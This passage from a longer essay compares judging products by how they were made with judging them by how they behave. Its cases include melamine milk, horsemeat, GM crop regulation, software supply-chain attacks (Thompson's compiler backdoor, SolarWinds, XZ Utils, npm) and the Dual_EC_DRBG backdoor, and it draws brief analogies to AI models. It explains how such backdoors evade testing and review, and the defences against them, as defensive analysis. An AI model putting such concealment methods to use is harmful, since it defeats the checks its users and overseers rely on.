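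Melamine, a white powder that manufacturers use in plastics and kitchen laminates, is about two-thirds nitrogen by weight. One gram of it therefore registers as about 4.25 grams of protein (0.667 × 6.38). Suppose a dealer has three litres of milk with 30 grams of protein in each, and adds a litre of water. The mixture contains only 22.5 grams per litre, too little for a dairy to accept. If the dealer stirs in about 7 grams of melamine, the test again shows 30 grams per litre, and he has an extra litre to sell.

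Chinese milk dealers did this on a large scale. One man sold them hundreds of tonnes of a "protein powder" made with melamine. By the end of 2008 the Chinese authorities had counted six deaths and about 294,000 infants with urinary problems, more than 50,000 of whom had been hospitalized. Melamine combined with uric acid in the babies' bodies to form kidney stones. Babies were especially exposed because many ate nothing but formula.

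The nitrogen test works well on unadulterated milk. It failed because suppliers knew how it worked and could buy nitrogen more cheaply than protein, much as whoever adulterated the heparin had found a cheap substance that slowed clotting. The method was already known, since melamine in Chinese wheat gluten had killed cats and dogs in North America in 2007, a year before the scandal. But Sanlu, the dairy company at the centre of the scandal, was exempt from routine government inspection because officials regarded it as a reliable brand, although its reputation was not evidence about the dealers who sold it milk. Inspectors later found melamine in infant formula from 22 of 109 companies, and the government abolished such exemptions for food.

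China then set limits on melamine and published methods for detecting it that separate and identify the chemicals in a sample. These methods are very good at finding melamine but won't find the next adulterant. Laboratories can also separate the protein from the rest of the milk before measuring its nitrogen, which prevents melamine and many similar adulterants from inflating the result. Even so, the Chinese authorities soon had to look for hydrolysed leather, a tannery waste made of broken-down protein. In 2010 China also lowered the minimum protein content of raw milk from 2.95% to 2.8%. Critics called this a favour to the dairy industry, but it reduced the temptation to cheat for farmers whose cows gave low-protein milk.

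### Controlling the process instead of testing the food

Long before the melamine scandal, many food companies had stopped relying mainly on tests of the finished product. In the 1960s the Pillsbury Company made food for American astronauts with NASA and the US Army's laboratories at Natick. Food poisoning in orbit could have been fatal. A small sample could miss contamination, just as a sample of 100 tablets can miss a rare fault, so Pillsbury found that it would have to use up much of each batch in tests to be confident that the rest was safe. It decided instead to control each step of production, a method that became known as hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP).

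A company that uses HACCP first lists what could go wrong at each step, such as bacteria in the raw ingredients or broken glass on the packing line. It then asks which steps can prevent or remove each hazard, and whether a later step would do so anyway. A step is a critical control point if control there is essential for safety and no later step would make up for a failure. In a dairy, chilling slows the growth of bacteria, but pasteurisation kills the dangerous ones and no later step does, so pasteurisation is a critical control point. The dairy sets a limit for it, commonly 72°C for 15 seconds, and measures the temperature continuously. If the milk is too cool, a valve sends it back to the heater. The dairy also keeps records so that inspectors can see what happened between visits.

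A thermometer checks all the milk and gives a reading immediately, while a bacterial culture takes a day or more and checks only a sample. The United States made HACCP compulsory for meat and poultry in 1996, three years after undercooked hamburgers from a restaurant chain killed four children. The European Union now requires it of nearly all food businesses other than farms. Companies still test finished food, mostly to check that their controls are working.

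HACCP can control only the hazards on the company's list. In 2008, a dairy could have pasteurised its milk correctly and still sold milk containing melamine, because pasteurisation doesn't destroy melamine and few companies had listed fraud by their own suppliers as a hazard. Since 2015, US rules have required food manufacturers to consider substances that someone might add for economic gain.

### Horsemeat and the qualities that buyers cannot detect

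In January 2013 the Food Safety Authority of Ireland announced that it had found horse DNA in ten of the 27 beef burger products it tested. In one, sold by the supermarket chain Tesco, the horsemeat amounted to 29% of the beef content. Within weeks, companies in several countries found ready meals whose "beef" was mostly or entirely horse. Some of the meat came from Romanian slaughterhouses that had sold it as horse, and traders further along the supply chain relabelled it as beef. When EU countries tested beef products that spring, they found horse DNA in 193 of 4,144 samples, or nearly 5%.

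Horsemeat is ordinary food in parts of Europe, and it was not making people ill. The main worry was phenylbutazone, a painkiller that vets give to horses and the law bars from human food. EU countries found it in 16 of the 3,115 horse carcasses they tested. England's chief medical officer calculated that a person would need to eat more than 500 pure horsemeat burgers a day to get a human dose. Sales of frozen burgers in Britain still fell by around 40%.

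Buyers had several reasons to refuse the burgers, and only some concerned safety. People who regard horses as companions did not want to eat them, even if the meat was safe. The Irish tests also found pig DNA in 23 of the 27 products, which mattered to Muslims and Jews. Others disliked paying beef prices for something cheaper. But the fraud also raised doubts about safety. A trader who would relabel a horse might also ignore the rule about painkillers, and a company that did not know which animal was in its lasagne could hardly know what medicines the animal had received. Low test results for phenylbutazone eased concern about that drug, but not the wider concern about the suppliers.

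Economists classify a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them. A shopper can judge a *search quality*, such as an apple's colour, before buying, but an *experience quality*, such as its taste, only by eating the apple. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence qualities*, which a buyer cannot judge even afterwards and has to take on trust. Their examples included repairs and surgery, where a customer may never find out whether the work was necessary. The species of the meat in a heavily seasoned lasagne is a credence quality for the diner, but a laboratory can identify it with a DNA test if someone orders one.

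Laboratory tests can't detect some credence qualities. Coffee tastes the same whatever the roaster paid the grower. A pesticide test may reveal that an organic farmer sprayed last month, but a clean result doesn't show that the farm followed organic rules, since a conventional crop may also be free of residues. Certifiers therefore audit the process. An organic inspector usually visits once a year to look at fields and stores, check purchase records for forbidden chemicals, and compare the quantity sold with what the land could have produced. Fair-trade auditors examine contracts and payments and interview farmers and workers. Similarly, an AI model's answers don't reveal what its developer paid the people who labelled its training data.

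A process label is only as reliable as the audit behind it. From 2010 to 2017 Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, sold more than $140 million of grain as organic when most of it was not. He had certificates and some organic fields, and the animals that ate the grain showed no ill effects that could have exposed him. His customers suffered a real loss because they did not get what the label promised, though they lost nothing in nutrition or safety.

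### Whether to regulate a crop or the way breeders made it

Governments regulating genetically modified crops have had to decide whether safety rules should depend on how a crop was made. Since the 1980s plant scientists have been able to insert genes into a crop, including genes from unrelated species. By 2015 farmers were growing engineered varieties on about 12% of the world's cropland, nearly all of them resistant to insects, to a weedkiller or to both. Some governments regulate the process, applying special rules to crops made with certain techniques. Others try to regulate the product, basing the rules on the plant's characteristics.

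The European Union regulates genetically modified crops according to how they were made. Its 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms covers any organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not happen naturally through mating or recombination. Such a crop needs a risk assessment and an authorisation, and food made from it needs a label. Canada regulates crops that are new and potentially harmful, whichever technique the breeder used. The United States relied on existing laws and described its policy as based on products, but its agencies decided which plants to regulate partly by how breeders had developed them. For example, the Department of Agriculture could regulate many engineered plants because it had authority over plant pests, and breeders often used a bacterial plant pest to insert new genes. In 2011 the department accepted that it had no authority over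 an engineered lawn grass whose makers had avoided using any plant pest. In 2020 it tried to move towards judging plants by their traits, but a federal court struck down the new rule in December 2024.

*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, makes the best-known argument for judging the product. Its committee of 20 experts heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 public comments and documents. The committee found no substantiated evidence that the engineered crops then on sale differed from conventional crops in their risk to human health, though it acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect. It also found no conclusive evidence that the engineered crops had caused environmental problems.

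To support its view of regulation, the committee compared two hypothetical breeders who each produce a plant that survives a weedkiller. One uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change a couple of the building blocks of a single protein. The other treats thousands of plants with radiation or chemicals, which alter their DNA at random, and then reads their DNA to find the few plants with only that same change. The two results would seem to have similar risks and benefits, so regulators are not separating them by the danger they pose when they class the first as genetically engineered and the second as conventional.

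The National Academies concluded that "it is the product, not the process, that should be regulated". They argued that even the size of a genetic change has little to do with how much the plant itself changes, and so little to do with its risk. Conventional breeding can also produce harmful plants. In the 1960s, American breeders used it to create the Lenape, a potato that made excellent crisps, but growers had to abandon it because it contained too much of a natural poison.

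The committee proposed tiered testing instead of rules based on breeding technique. Developers would compare a new variety with a familiar one, looking at its DNA, the genes active in its cells, and the proteins and other molecules its cells make. A variety with no worrying new traits or unintended changes would need no further tests. Others would face more scrutiny depending on their novelty, their potential for harm, and the number of people or habitats exposed to them. If the comparison works as well as the committee hoped, then once its results are known, the breeding method gives no further information about the plant's safety.

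Genetically modified crops are the strongest precedent in this history for ignoring how a thing was made. Experts reviewed two decades of experience with the unpopular technique and found that its use was a poor guide to harm. Many people who expected danger because the process seemed unnatural were mistaken about the evidence, whatever their moral objections.

However, the precedent depends on two advantages that plant scientists have. They can compare a new maize variety with maize that people have eaten for centuries, and they can look inside the plant as well as watch it grow. The committee was therefore asking for much more than behavioural evidence. An engineer can copy every weight in a large AI model but cannot yet list the changes that matter in the way a geneticist can list altered genes. No older model has a comparable history of safe use either. The committee's reasoning therefore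 supports ignoring how a model was developed only where an assessor could inspect the finished model about as thoroughly as scientists can inspect a plant.

### The case for rules about process

Supporters of process rules can accept most of the committee's findings. The committee itself warned against general claims about engineered crops, because farmers had widely used only two engineered traits and other traits would probably have different effects. A good record for insect-resistant maize is weak evidence about a plant with an altered metabolism. Older techniques have a longer and more varied record. The 2001 directive exempts plants bred using radiation or chemicals because people had grown and eaten many of them for decades. A technique without that history may be just as safe, but a cautious regulator can reasonably ask for evidence first.

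An assessor can also use facts about the process to decide what to test. The National Academies describe international guidelines under which an assessment of engineered food should include details of the organism that supplied a new gene, including whether it is poisonous or causes allergies. In the 1990s a seed company put a gene from Brazil nuts into soybeans to improve them as animal feed. Scientists knew where the gene came from, so they tested the soybeans against blood serum from people with nut allergies. The company dropped the product because the serum reacted. A standard comparison of nutrients would probably have missed the problem.

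Some harms depend less on the plant than on what farmers do with it. Many American farmers who grew weedkiller-resistant crops sprayed the same chemical, glyphosate, year after year, and weeds evolved resistance to it. Neither an examination of the seed before sale nor a rule about breeding methods would have detected that harm. The Department of Agriculture held that it had no power to require monitoring after approval. The committee thought that monitoring might have slowed the spread of the resistant weeds, and recommended giving regulators the power to require it.

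Process rules can also be defended on grounds other than safety. The committee found that the health evidence did not justify compulsory labels on engineered food, but it accepted that there were other strong reasons for them, such as consumers' freedom to choose. Critics reply that a compulsory label suggests a danger that the evidence does not support. Voluntary labels partly avoid this problem, because shoppers who want food made without genetic engineering can pay for it, as buyers of organic food do, without asking the state to declare the alternative unsafe. By the time of the committee's report, 1,500 American brands with annual sales of more than $11 billion were taking part in one private scheme for such labels.

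### Europe's new law on gene-edited plants

In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the 2001 directive covered plants produced by newer methods of altering genes, such as gene editing. A plant with one precisely chosen mutation then needed full authorisation, while a plant with many random mutations from radiation did not. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) changed this on 17 June 2026. It covers plants whose makers edited existing DNA or inserted DNA from a plant that breeders could have crossed with the crop. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old rules.

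The regulation divides the plants it covers into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and the law will treat them almost like any other crop once officials have verified their status. An edited plant qualifies only if each substitution or insertion involves no more than 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, although deletions can be of any length. It may have no more than three such changes in any protein-coding sequence, and no more than 20 in each basic set of its chromosomes. Officials are to examine the plant the breeder wants to release and disregard any modification the breeder made and later removed. All other plants covered by the regulation go into category 2, which still requires a risk assessment, authorisation and GMO labels.

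EUbusiness, a news site, describes the law as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic make-up, but the shift is incomplete. The numerical limits measure how closely a plant resembles the results of conventional breeding, and by the National Academies' reasoning the size of a genetic change is a poor measure of risk. Edited plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1. The EU's legislators justify the weedkiller exclusion by the danger of resistant weeds, but acknowledge that this danger arises "regardless of the breeding technique". A conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance does not need a GMO authorisation, so whether the rule covers a plant still depends on the breeding technique.

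The legislators also had a practical reason to relax the old rules. Inspectors can usually detect a gene from an unrelated species, but if two plants have identical DNA, no laboratory can tell whether gene editing, conventional breeding or chance produced the change. Enforcing a rule about technique then depends entirely on records, and an importer who falsifies them may never be caught. In some cases, gene editing is therefore a credence quality even for the regulator, as fair pay is for the coffee drinker.

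Even so, the law lets people find out how category 1 plants were bred. Their seeds must carry a label, and a public database will show which techniques the breeder used. Organic farmers may not use these plants, at least until the EU has further considered whether they fit organic principles, though farmers will not lose organic status over accidental traces. These provisions make sense if the plants are as safe as others and some people still have reasons to avoid them. However, food from category 1 plants needs no GMO label, so shoppers who want to avoid it will have to rely on organic or other voluntary labels.

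National governments also keep some power to refuse crops that the EU has judged safe. In February 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the procedure that Italy had used to ban modified maize, in a case about an Italian farmer who had planted it despite the ban (*Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation*, 2026). A country can ask to have its territory left out of an authorisation, and the restriction takes effect if the company holding the authorisation does not object. Countries will keep this power for category 2 plants.

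England had already moved in the same direction, and the dispute there has been about labels. Regulations made in 2025 allow food from "precision bred" plants, whose genetic changes could have come from traditional breeding, to be sold without a compulsory label. The claimants in the High Court case *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State for Environment* (2026) included Joseph Wookey, whose family runs a 2,000-hectare organic farm in Wiltshire, and Joanna Blythman, a food journalist who avoids genetically modified food. Wookey argued that he could lose his organic certification if he had no practical way to keep such plants out of his supplies. On 4 June 2026 the judge ruled in the claimants' favour on one ground: officials had wrongly told the minister that he could require labels only on seed, which made his decision irrational in law. The judge rejected their human-rights and environmental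 arguments and did not rule that labels were necessary, so a minister who understood his powers might still decide against them.

The EU law is now being challenged in court. *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, by GMWatch, a campaign group opposed to these crops, reports that Slovakia has brought a case before the Court of Justice and German organic breeders have brought another before the EU's General Court. The Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, spoke of fears for people's health and said the law was only about business, according to Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026), a Czech news report. SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports Slovakia, puts more weight on the loss of labels and traceability, and argues that the new law conflicts with the 2018 judgment. But that judgment interpreted the 2001 directive, which the EU's legislators can change, so Slovakia will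 probably need to show that the new law breaches some higher rule. Unless a court intervenes, the new rules will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, every gene-edited plant in the EU remains subject to the existing GMO rules.

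## Software that was compromised before it was shipped

An inspector can compare two copies of a program bit by bit, which nobody can do with two vials of heparin or two litres of milk. Software makers have used this to develop unusually detailed ways of recording and checking how a product was made, largely because attackers had learned to alter programs before users received them. The altered programs usually still worked normally, and many carried genuine digital signatures.

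Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into an executable, the machine instructions that computers run and hardly anyone reads. A reviewer who approves the source code therefore assumes that the executable matches it.

### A flaw that appears in no source code

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, challenged this assumption in his lecture accepting the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. He gave the lecture in October 1983, according to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023), and published it the next year as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). In it, he described "the cutest program I ever wrote", starting with two harmless facts.

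The first is that a programmer can write a program that prints a copy of itself, along with any other material the programmer chooses. The second concerns compilers written in the language they translate, so that each version of the compiler produces the next. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to accept a new symbol for the "vertical tab" character, whose code is 11. She first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source code and compiles it. The new executable contains the number, so she can then replace the number in the source code with the symbol. The number no longer appears in the source code, but every later version of the compiler will still use it.

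Thompson showed that a backdoor can persist in the same way. He altered the C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the program would also accept a password he had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled itself. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete them from the source code. The corrupted compiler would still turn the clean source code into another corrupted compiler, and would still produce a corrupted login program, "with no trace in source anywhere".

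He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Reading the source code is no protection, and the same trick could work in other tools that handle programs, or in a chip's built-in instructions, where it would be even harder to find. Taken literally, his conclusion rules out trusting nearly any computer, since hardly anyone writes their own compiler, let alone makes their own processor. The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. The argument proves that reviewing source code can't rule out a backdoor, but it doesn't show how common such backdoors are.

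David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a related attack from 2015, in which developers of iPhone apps downloaded a counterfeit copy of Xcode, the Apple program they used to build them. The counterfeit added malicious code to whatever they built, so they could not have found it by reading their own source code. The security company FireEye estimated that this affected more than 4,000 apps.

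Thompson also tried his corrupted compiler on real users, though it never left his organisation. Because of a mistake he made, it grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. People noticed this and tinkered with the compiler until it stopped copying the backdoor, but Thompson was not sure they ever realised what they had found. Wheeler warns against expecting future attackers to make such mistakes.

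### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler, a computer scientist, built on a brief suggestion by the programmer Henry Spencer to develop diverse double-compiling, a way to detect Thompson's attack. Suppose a supplier provides a compiler's source code and an executable, A, which the supplier says was compiled from it. In the simplest case, the check has three steps.

1. Compile the source code with a different compiler, T. The result, B, will contain different instructions from A, because T translates differently, but it should do the same job as A, because both came from the same source code.
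2. Use B to compile the source code again, which produces C.
3. Compare C with A. If A is honest, A and B translate any program in the same way, so C should match A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's alterations and T does not, C will lack them and the two will differ.

The check works only if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, as most do or can be made to do. Wheeler proved formally that, under certain assumptions, a match shows the executable corresponds to the source code. He also tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted.

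T can have flaws and even contain malicious code, as long as it has no hidden code that would affect this check. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and the defender can choose T after the attack. If one compiler in 100 were corrupted and the corruptions were independent, both would be corrupted in only one case in 10,000, but independence is hard to guarantee. Volunteers applied the method to GNU Mes, a small compiler that developers use as a starting point for rebuilding a whole operating system from source code. They got identical results on three versions of Linux, but they used three editions of the same compiler, GCC. Wheeler considers this a real but limited gain in confidence because the three systems had so much in common.

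A match also doesn't show that the source code is trustworthy, because a backdoor written openly into it would pass the check. After a match, a reviewer can read the source code instead of the executable, but somebody still has to read it. Corrupted hardware is a further problem, since comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files.

Wheeler replies to Thompson that everyone in a modern society has to trust other people, and that the real problem was having no independent way to check them. His method provides an independent check of the step from source code to executable. The two best-known attacks of recent years show what can go wrong at that step and before it.

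### SolarWinds and the valid signature

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. Intruders broke into the computers the company used to build Orion. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). The intruders got test code into an Orion update in October 2019, and by February 2020 they were inserting a backdoor.

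CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, explains in its technical report *SUNSPOT* that the intruders had installed a program that replaced one of Orion's source files during a build. They made sure the builds did not fail, since a failure would have made the developers investigate. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as an ordinary update (Krebs on Security, 2021).

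The signature correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since the company signed it, but the intruders had changed it before then. A tamper-proof seal on one of Baxter's contaminated vials would have been useless for the same reason. Ranbaxy's customers were misled by false records, whereas SolarWinds' customers had an accurate record that didn't show whether the update had been altered before it was signed.

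Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, GAO reports, but the intruders used the backdoor against only a small number of valuable targets. These included nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies, according to CyberScoop. For the other customers, Orion probably worked as usual, much as contaminated heparin seemed to work for most patients.

FireEye exposed the attack after the intruders broke into its own network. It told Congress that in late November 2020 it looked into an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. This often happens innocently when people buy new phones. The investigation led to Orion, and FireEye's staff went through 50,000 lines of source code to establish that there was a backdoor, one of its executives told Bloomberg Law (*FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack*, 2020). SolarWinds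 later acknowledged that two earlier customer support inquiries appeared to be related to the attack, according to SC Media. Behavioural evidence eventually exposed the backdoor, but this took some ten months, and the decisive clue was what the intruders did in a customer's network, not how Orion performed.

### XZ Utils and the slow login

XZ Utils is a set of free data compression programs included in most versions of Linux. In 2024 its official releases contained a backdoor, put there by someone who was apparently authorized to publish them. An account in the name of Jia Tan had been making useful contributions since 2021 and had become one of the project's maintainers.

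Andres Freund, a database developer who stressed that he was not a security researcher, noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian, a widely used Linux system, were using a lot of processing power. A memory-checking tool was also reporting errors. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that the computer normally took 0.299 seconds to reject a login from a nonexistent user, but took 0.807 seconds with the new version of XZ installed. He traced the extra half-second to the backdoor and warned other developers on a public mailing list on 29 March 2024.

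At first Freund assumed somebody had tampered with Debian's copy, but the malicious code came from the original project. Most of it was in the project's public source code, disguised as test files. A small part that activated it was only in the archives that the project released for others to build from. Freund thought it unlikely that an outsider had taken over the maintainer's computer, because the maintainer had discussed "fixes" for the resulting errors on several mailing lists.

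The provenance evidence for XZ looked good. The releases came from the right project and from a recognised maintainer with a record of useful work. On the day of the disclosure another developer, Liguori (2024), in *Re*, pointed out that the attacker clearly had the signing key as well. A careful comparison of the archive with the public source code would have revealed a discrepancy, but apparently nobody had done this. The backdoor was discovered because of a slow login. By then few Linux systems, mostly pre-release versions, had adopted the affected releases, so most users had not been exposed.

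Freund's discovery is a strong argument for judging software by its behaviour, but it depended on luck. If the attacker had written faster code, Freund might have noticed nothing. The backdoor also stayed inactive under some of the conditions an investigator might use, so an ordinary test could easily have missed it. Thompson's compiler and XZ both attracted attention because their creators made mistakes, and an attack without such a mistake may never become known. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often behavioural evidence reveals a backdoor.

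Provenance became useful again once Freund had found the flaw. Liguori wrote that he would not trust even older archives from the project's website, since the attacker could have altered those too. His distrust was not based on any fault seen in the older files, and it did not require a moral objection to the project, whose original maintainer had himself been deceived.

### What a signature or a list of ingredients can show

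A digital signature is a number that a publisher calculates from a file using a secret key. Anyone can use a matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. This protects users from copies that a third party has altered. A signature cannot show that the file was sound when the publisher signed it, or that the publisher was honest. Wheeler quotes the developers of Qubes, a security-focused operating system, who warn that properly signed code may still contain a backdoor if a developer is malicious, has been coerced or has a compromised laptop.

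Signing is the most widely used of these measures in 2026. Phones generally won't install unsigned apps, Windows and macOS warn about unsigned programs, and the main Linux systems check package signatures. Some developers now sign AI models as well.

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, including those written by other people. It is most useful after somebody finds a flaw. When the XZ backdoor was disclosed on 29 March 2024, an organisation with accurate lists could have searched them for the two bad versions and known within minutes which of its machines to repair. Before then, the lists would have given no warning, because both versions were recent official releases of a respected program. A list can't show that a component is sound, and it may be incomplete or false. It also wouldn't have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, which the intruders hid inside one of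 the company's own files.

Governments have done much to spread these lists. In May 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, a US executive order promoted them for software sold to the federal government. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is due to require manufacturers of most products containing software to list at least the components they include directly, starting in December 2027. Manufacturers won't have to publish the lists. In 2026, many companies produce them because a customer asks, and outsiders often can't see them. Similar lists for AI models can include datasets and base models.

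### Building the same program twice

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same executable. This is hard to achieve because compilers may record the time of the build or process files in a varying order. Once developers have removed such differences, several people can build the program on separate machines and compare the results. If the results match, it hardly matters who built the official copy or how secure their computer was, unless the same tampering affected every machine.

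Wheeler recommends reproducible builds as a defence against attacks like the one on SolarWinds. A second build on a clean computer would have produced a different file from the one the company shipped. But Orion's source code was not public, so only SolarWinds or somebody it trusted could have run the second build.

A reproducible build would have given false assurance about XZ. It shows that an executable came from particular source code and tools, but the attacker had corrupted the released archive that people were building from. Two honest people who built the program from that archive would have got matching copies, both containing the backdoor.

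Free software projects use reproducible builds far more than commercial companies do. Debian's volunteers can reproduce more than 90% of its packages in their tests, and Tails, a privacy-focused operating system, publishes instructions for checking its releases. The messaging service Telegram lets people check its phone apps, though Apple's restrictions make this difficult on iPhones. But a reproducible build protects users only if somebody reproduces it. Cox wrote in 2023 that even for open-source systems like Linux, "approximately no one checks" that the distributed executables match the source code.

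### The levels of SLSA

An attestation is a signed statement of how a piece of software was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard for what attestations should contain and how far users can rely on them. SLSA compares a bill of materials to the ingredients label on food, and itself to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels for the step from source code to finished package.

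| Build level | What it requires | Protection against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Almost none, since the record is easy to forge, but it helps to prevent mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Against changes made after the build |
| 3 | A hardened service that keeps builds from affecting one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Against changes made during the build |

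The SolarWinds intruders made their change during the build, so level 2 would not have been enough. SLSA says only that the higher levels would have made such an attack harder. That caution is sensible because the intruders had compromised the build system, which also creates the record.

These levels do not cover the writing of source code, where the XZ attack began. SLSA (2025) added separate levels for source code in version 1.2, released that November. SLSA's *Source* requires developers at the lowest level to keep their code in a version control system, and at the highest level it requires two trusted people to agree to every change to protected code. At the highest level, the XZ attacker would have needed to deceive a second maintainer or control a second trusted account. That would have made the attack harder, but a reviewer might still have accepted malicious code disguised as test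 files, and many small volunteer projects don't have a second maintainer.

SLSA explicitly does not assess whether programmers wrote secure code or address organisations that produce malicious software on purpose. A package's level also does not cover the packages it depends on, so a product at level 3 can contain a component at level 0. SLSA's *Tracks* describes drafts of two further sets of levels, one for the computers that carry out builds and one for outside components, but version 1.2 was still current in December 2026.

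Use of the standard is uneven. npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, can attach attestations that meet build level 2, but level 3 usually requires significant changes to the build service. SLSA (2026) acknowledges that few organisations can check every attestation for all the software they depend on. It suggests that a trusted verifier could check them and publish a signed summary, which is practical but gives users one more organisation to trust.

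### Valid attestations on malicious packages

An attack on npm in May 2026 showed the risk of treating an attestation as a certificate of quality. On 11 May attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. Users who installed them risked having their passwords and keys stolen. The packages had valid attestations that correctly named the project, source code and build process, because the attackers had run their own code inside TanStack's real build process.

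StepSecurity, a security company, said that the packages had attestations at build level 3, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. SLSA disputed this, saying that npm's attestations reach only level 2 and that the build service lacked the separation between builds that level 3 requires and that would have blocked this route. SLSA has an interest in defending its highest level, but its published standard already included this requirement. The two agree on the more important point that an attestation can identify the process that produced a package but cannot show that the process was working as its owners intended.

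A user who checked that the packages came from the expected builder would have accepted them. An independent build from TanStack's real source code, on a separate system, would have given a different result. The build service's records also showed that both runs that published malicious packages had failed, and SLSA points out that an alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

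Outside researchers found the malicious packages about 20 minutes after they appeared, according to InfoQ (2026). The SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for about ten months. Packages on npm are public, so anyone can compare a new one with earlier versions, whereas Orion's customers had little to rely on beyond a signature and the company's assurances.

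## The unexplained numbers in US encryption standards

SolarWinds' customers had a valid signature, but it proved less than they supposed. Users of a common American encryption standard had the opposite problem. From 2000 until October 2026, nobody could explain where some of its numbers came from, although cryptographers had studied the resulting codes for decades without finding a way to break them.

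### What an elliptic-curve standard fixes

Websites and browsers use elliptic-curve cryptography to prove who they are and to agree on secret keys. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as

y² = x³ − 3x + b

In cryptography, x and y are whole numbers, and computers keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime p. Each solution to the curve's equation is called a point. Adding two points by a set rule gives a third, so a computer can add together n copies of a point. A user picks a secret number n and publishes the point nG, where G is a fixed starting point called the base point. Computing nG is quick, but for a well-chosen curve nobody knows a practical way to work back to n. On P-256, one of the most common curves, the best general method takes about 2^128 steps.

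The standard fixes p, b and G so that everyone's software works together. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, published 15 curves in 2000. A weakness in one of them would expose everyone who used it.

Some values of b are known to produce weak curves. For example, if a curve has exactly p points, an attacker can easily recover n. Anyone can check a proposed curve for known weaknesses, but not for one that only its designer knows about. This worried people because NIST's curves came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

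### Why hashing a seed was not enough

When the NSA offered its curves to a banking standards committee in the late 1990s, the committee adopted a procedure meant to show that nobody had hand-picked them. The designer puts an arbitrary number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles any input into an output of fixed length. The output determines b, and the designer publishes the seed so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

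Nobody can practically run a good hash function backwards, so a designer who already has a weak b in mind can't find a seed that leads to it. In its standard, the committee called the procedure proof that the numbers "were indeed generated at random". But the cryptographers Bernstein and Lange (2024) point out in *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* that it proves only that the numbers came out of the hash function.

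A critic named Scott had explained the gap in 1999. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency could hash seeds until one produced a weak curve, then publish only that seed. Nobody who saw it could tell how many seeds the agency had tried.

If one curve in a billion has a weakness, finding such a curve takes about a billion tries on average. Bernstein and Lange cite a 1998 experiment in which one desktop computer examined 3,569 curves in 52 hours, or about 52 seconds each. At that speed, 10,000 such computers would need two months to examine a billion curves. Only 16 of the curves in the experiment had a prime number of points, as NIST's curves of this type do. The search could therefore take about 220 times as long, unless the weakness was quicker to detect than the number of points. The search would have required a lot of computing in 1997, but a large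 intelligence agency might have managed it.

### The backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG

Another NIST standard increased suspicion of the seeds. Encryption programs need random numbers to make secret keys, and an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST approved several random number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and the standard did not explain how they were chosen.

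In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number s. It calculates the point sQ and releases most of it as output, then calculates sP to get its next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the points picked a number k and set P equal to kQ. That person can multiply sQ by k to get ksQ, which equals sP, and can then calculate the next secret number and every later output. The generator holds back 16 bits of each point, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

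Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson announced this at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They could not show that anybody knew k. Testing the generator or inspecting all of its code would not have revealed this either, because the generator works in exactly the same way whether or not somebody knows k. Any backdoor would have consisted of somebody knowing k, so only the history of P and Q could show whether there was one.

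NIST kept the Dual_EC_DRBG generator for another six years. In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA was spending $250 million a year on a programme to "insert vulnerabilities" into commercial systems and influence standards. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) recounts that the reports gave Dual_EC_DRBG as an example of a standard with an NSA backdoor. NIST reopened the standard for public comment, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft guidance.

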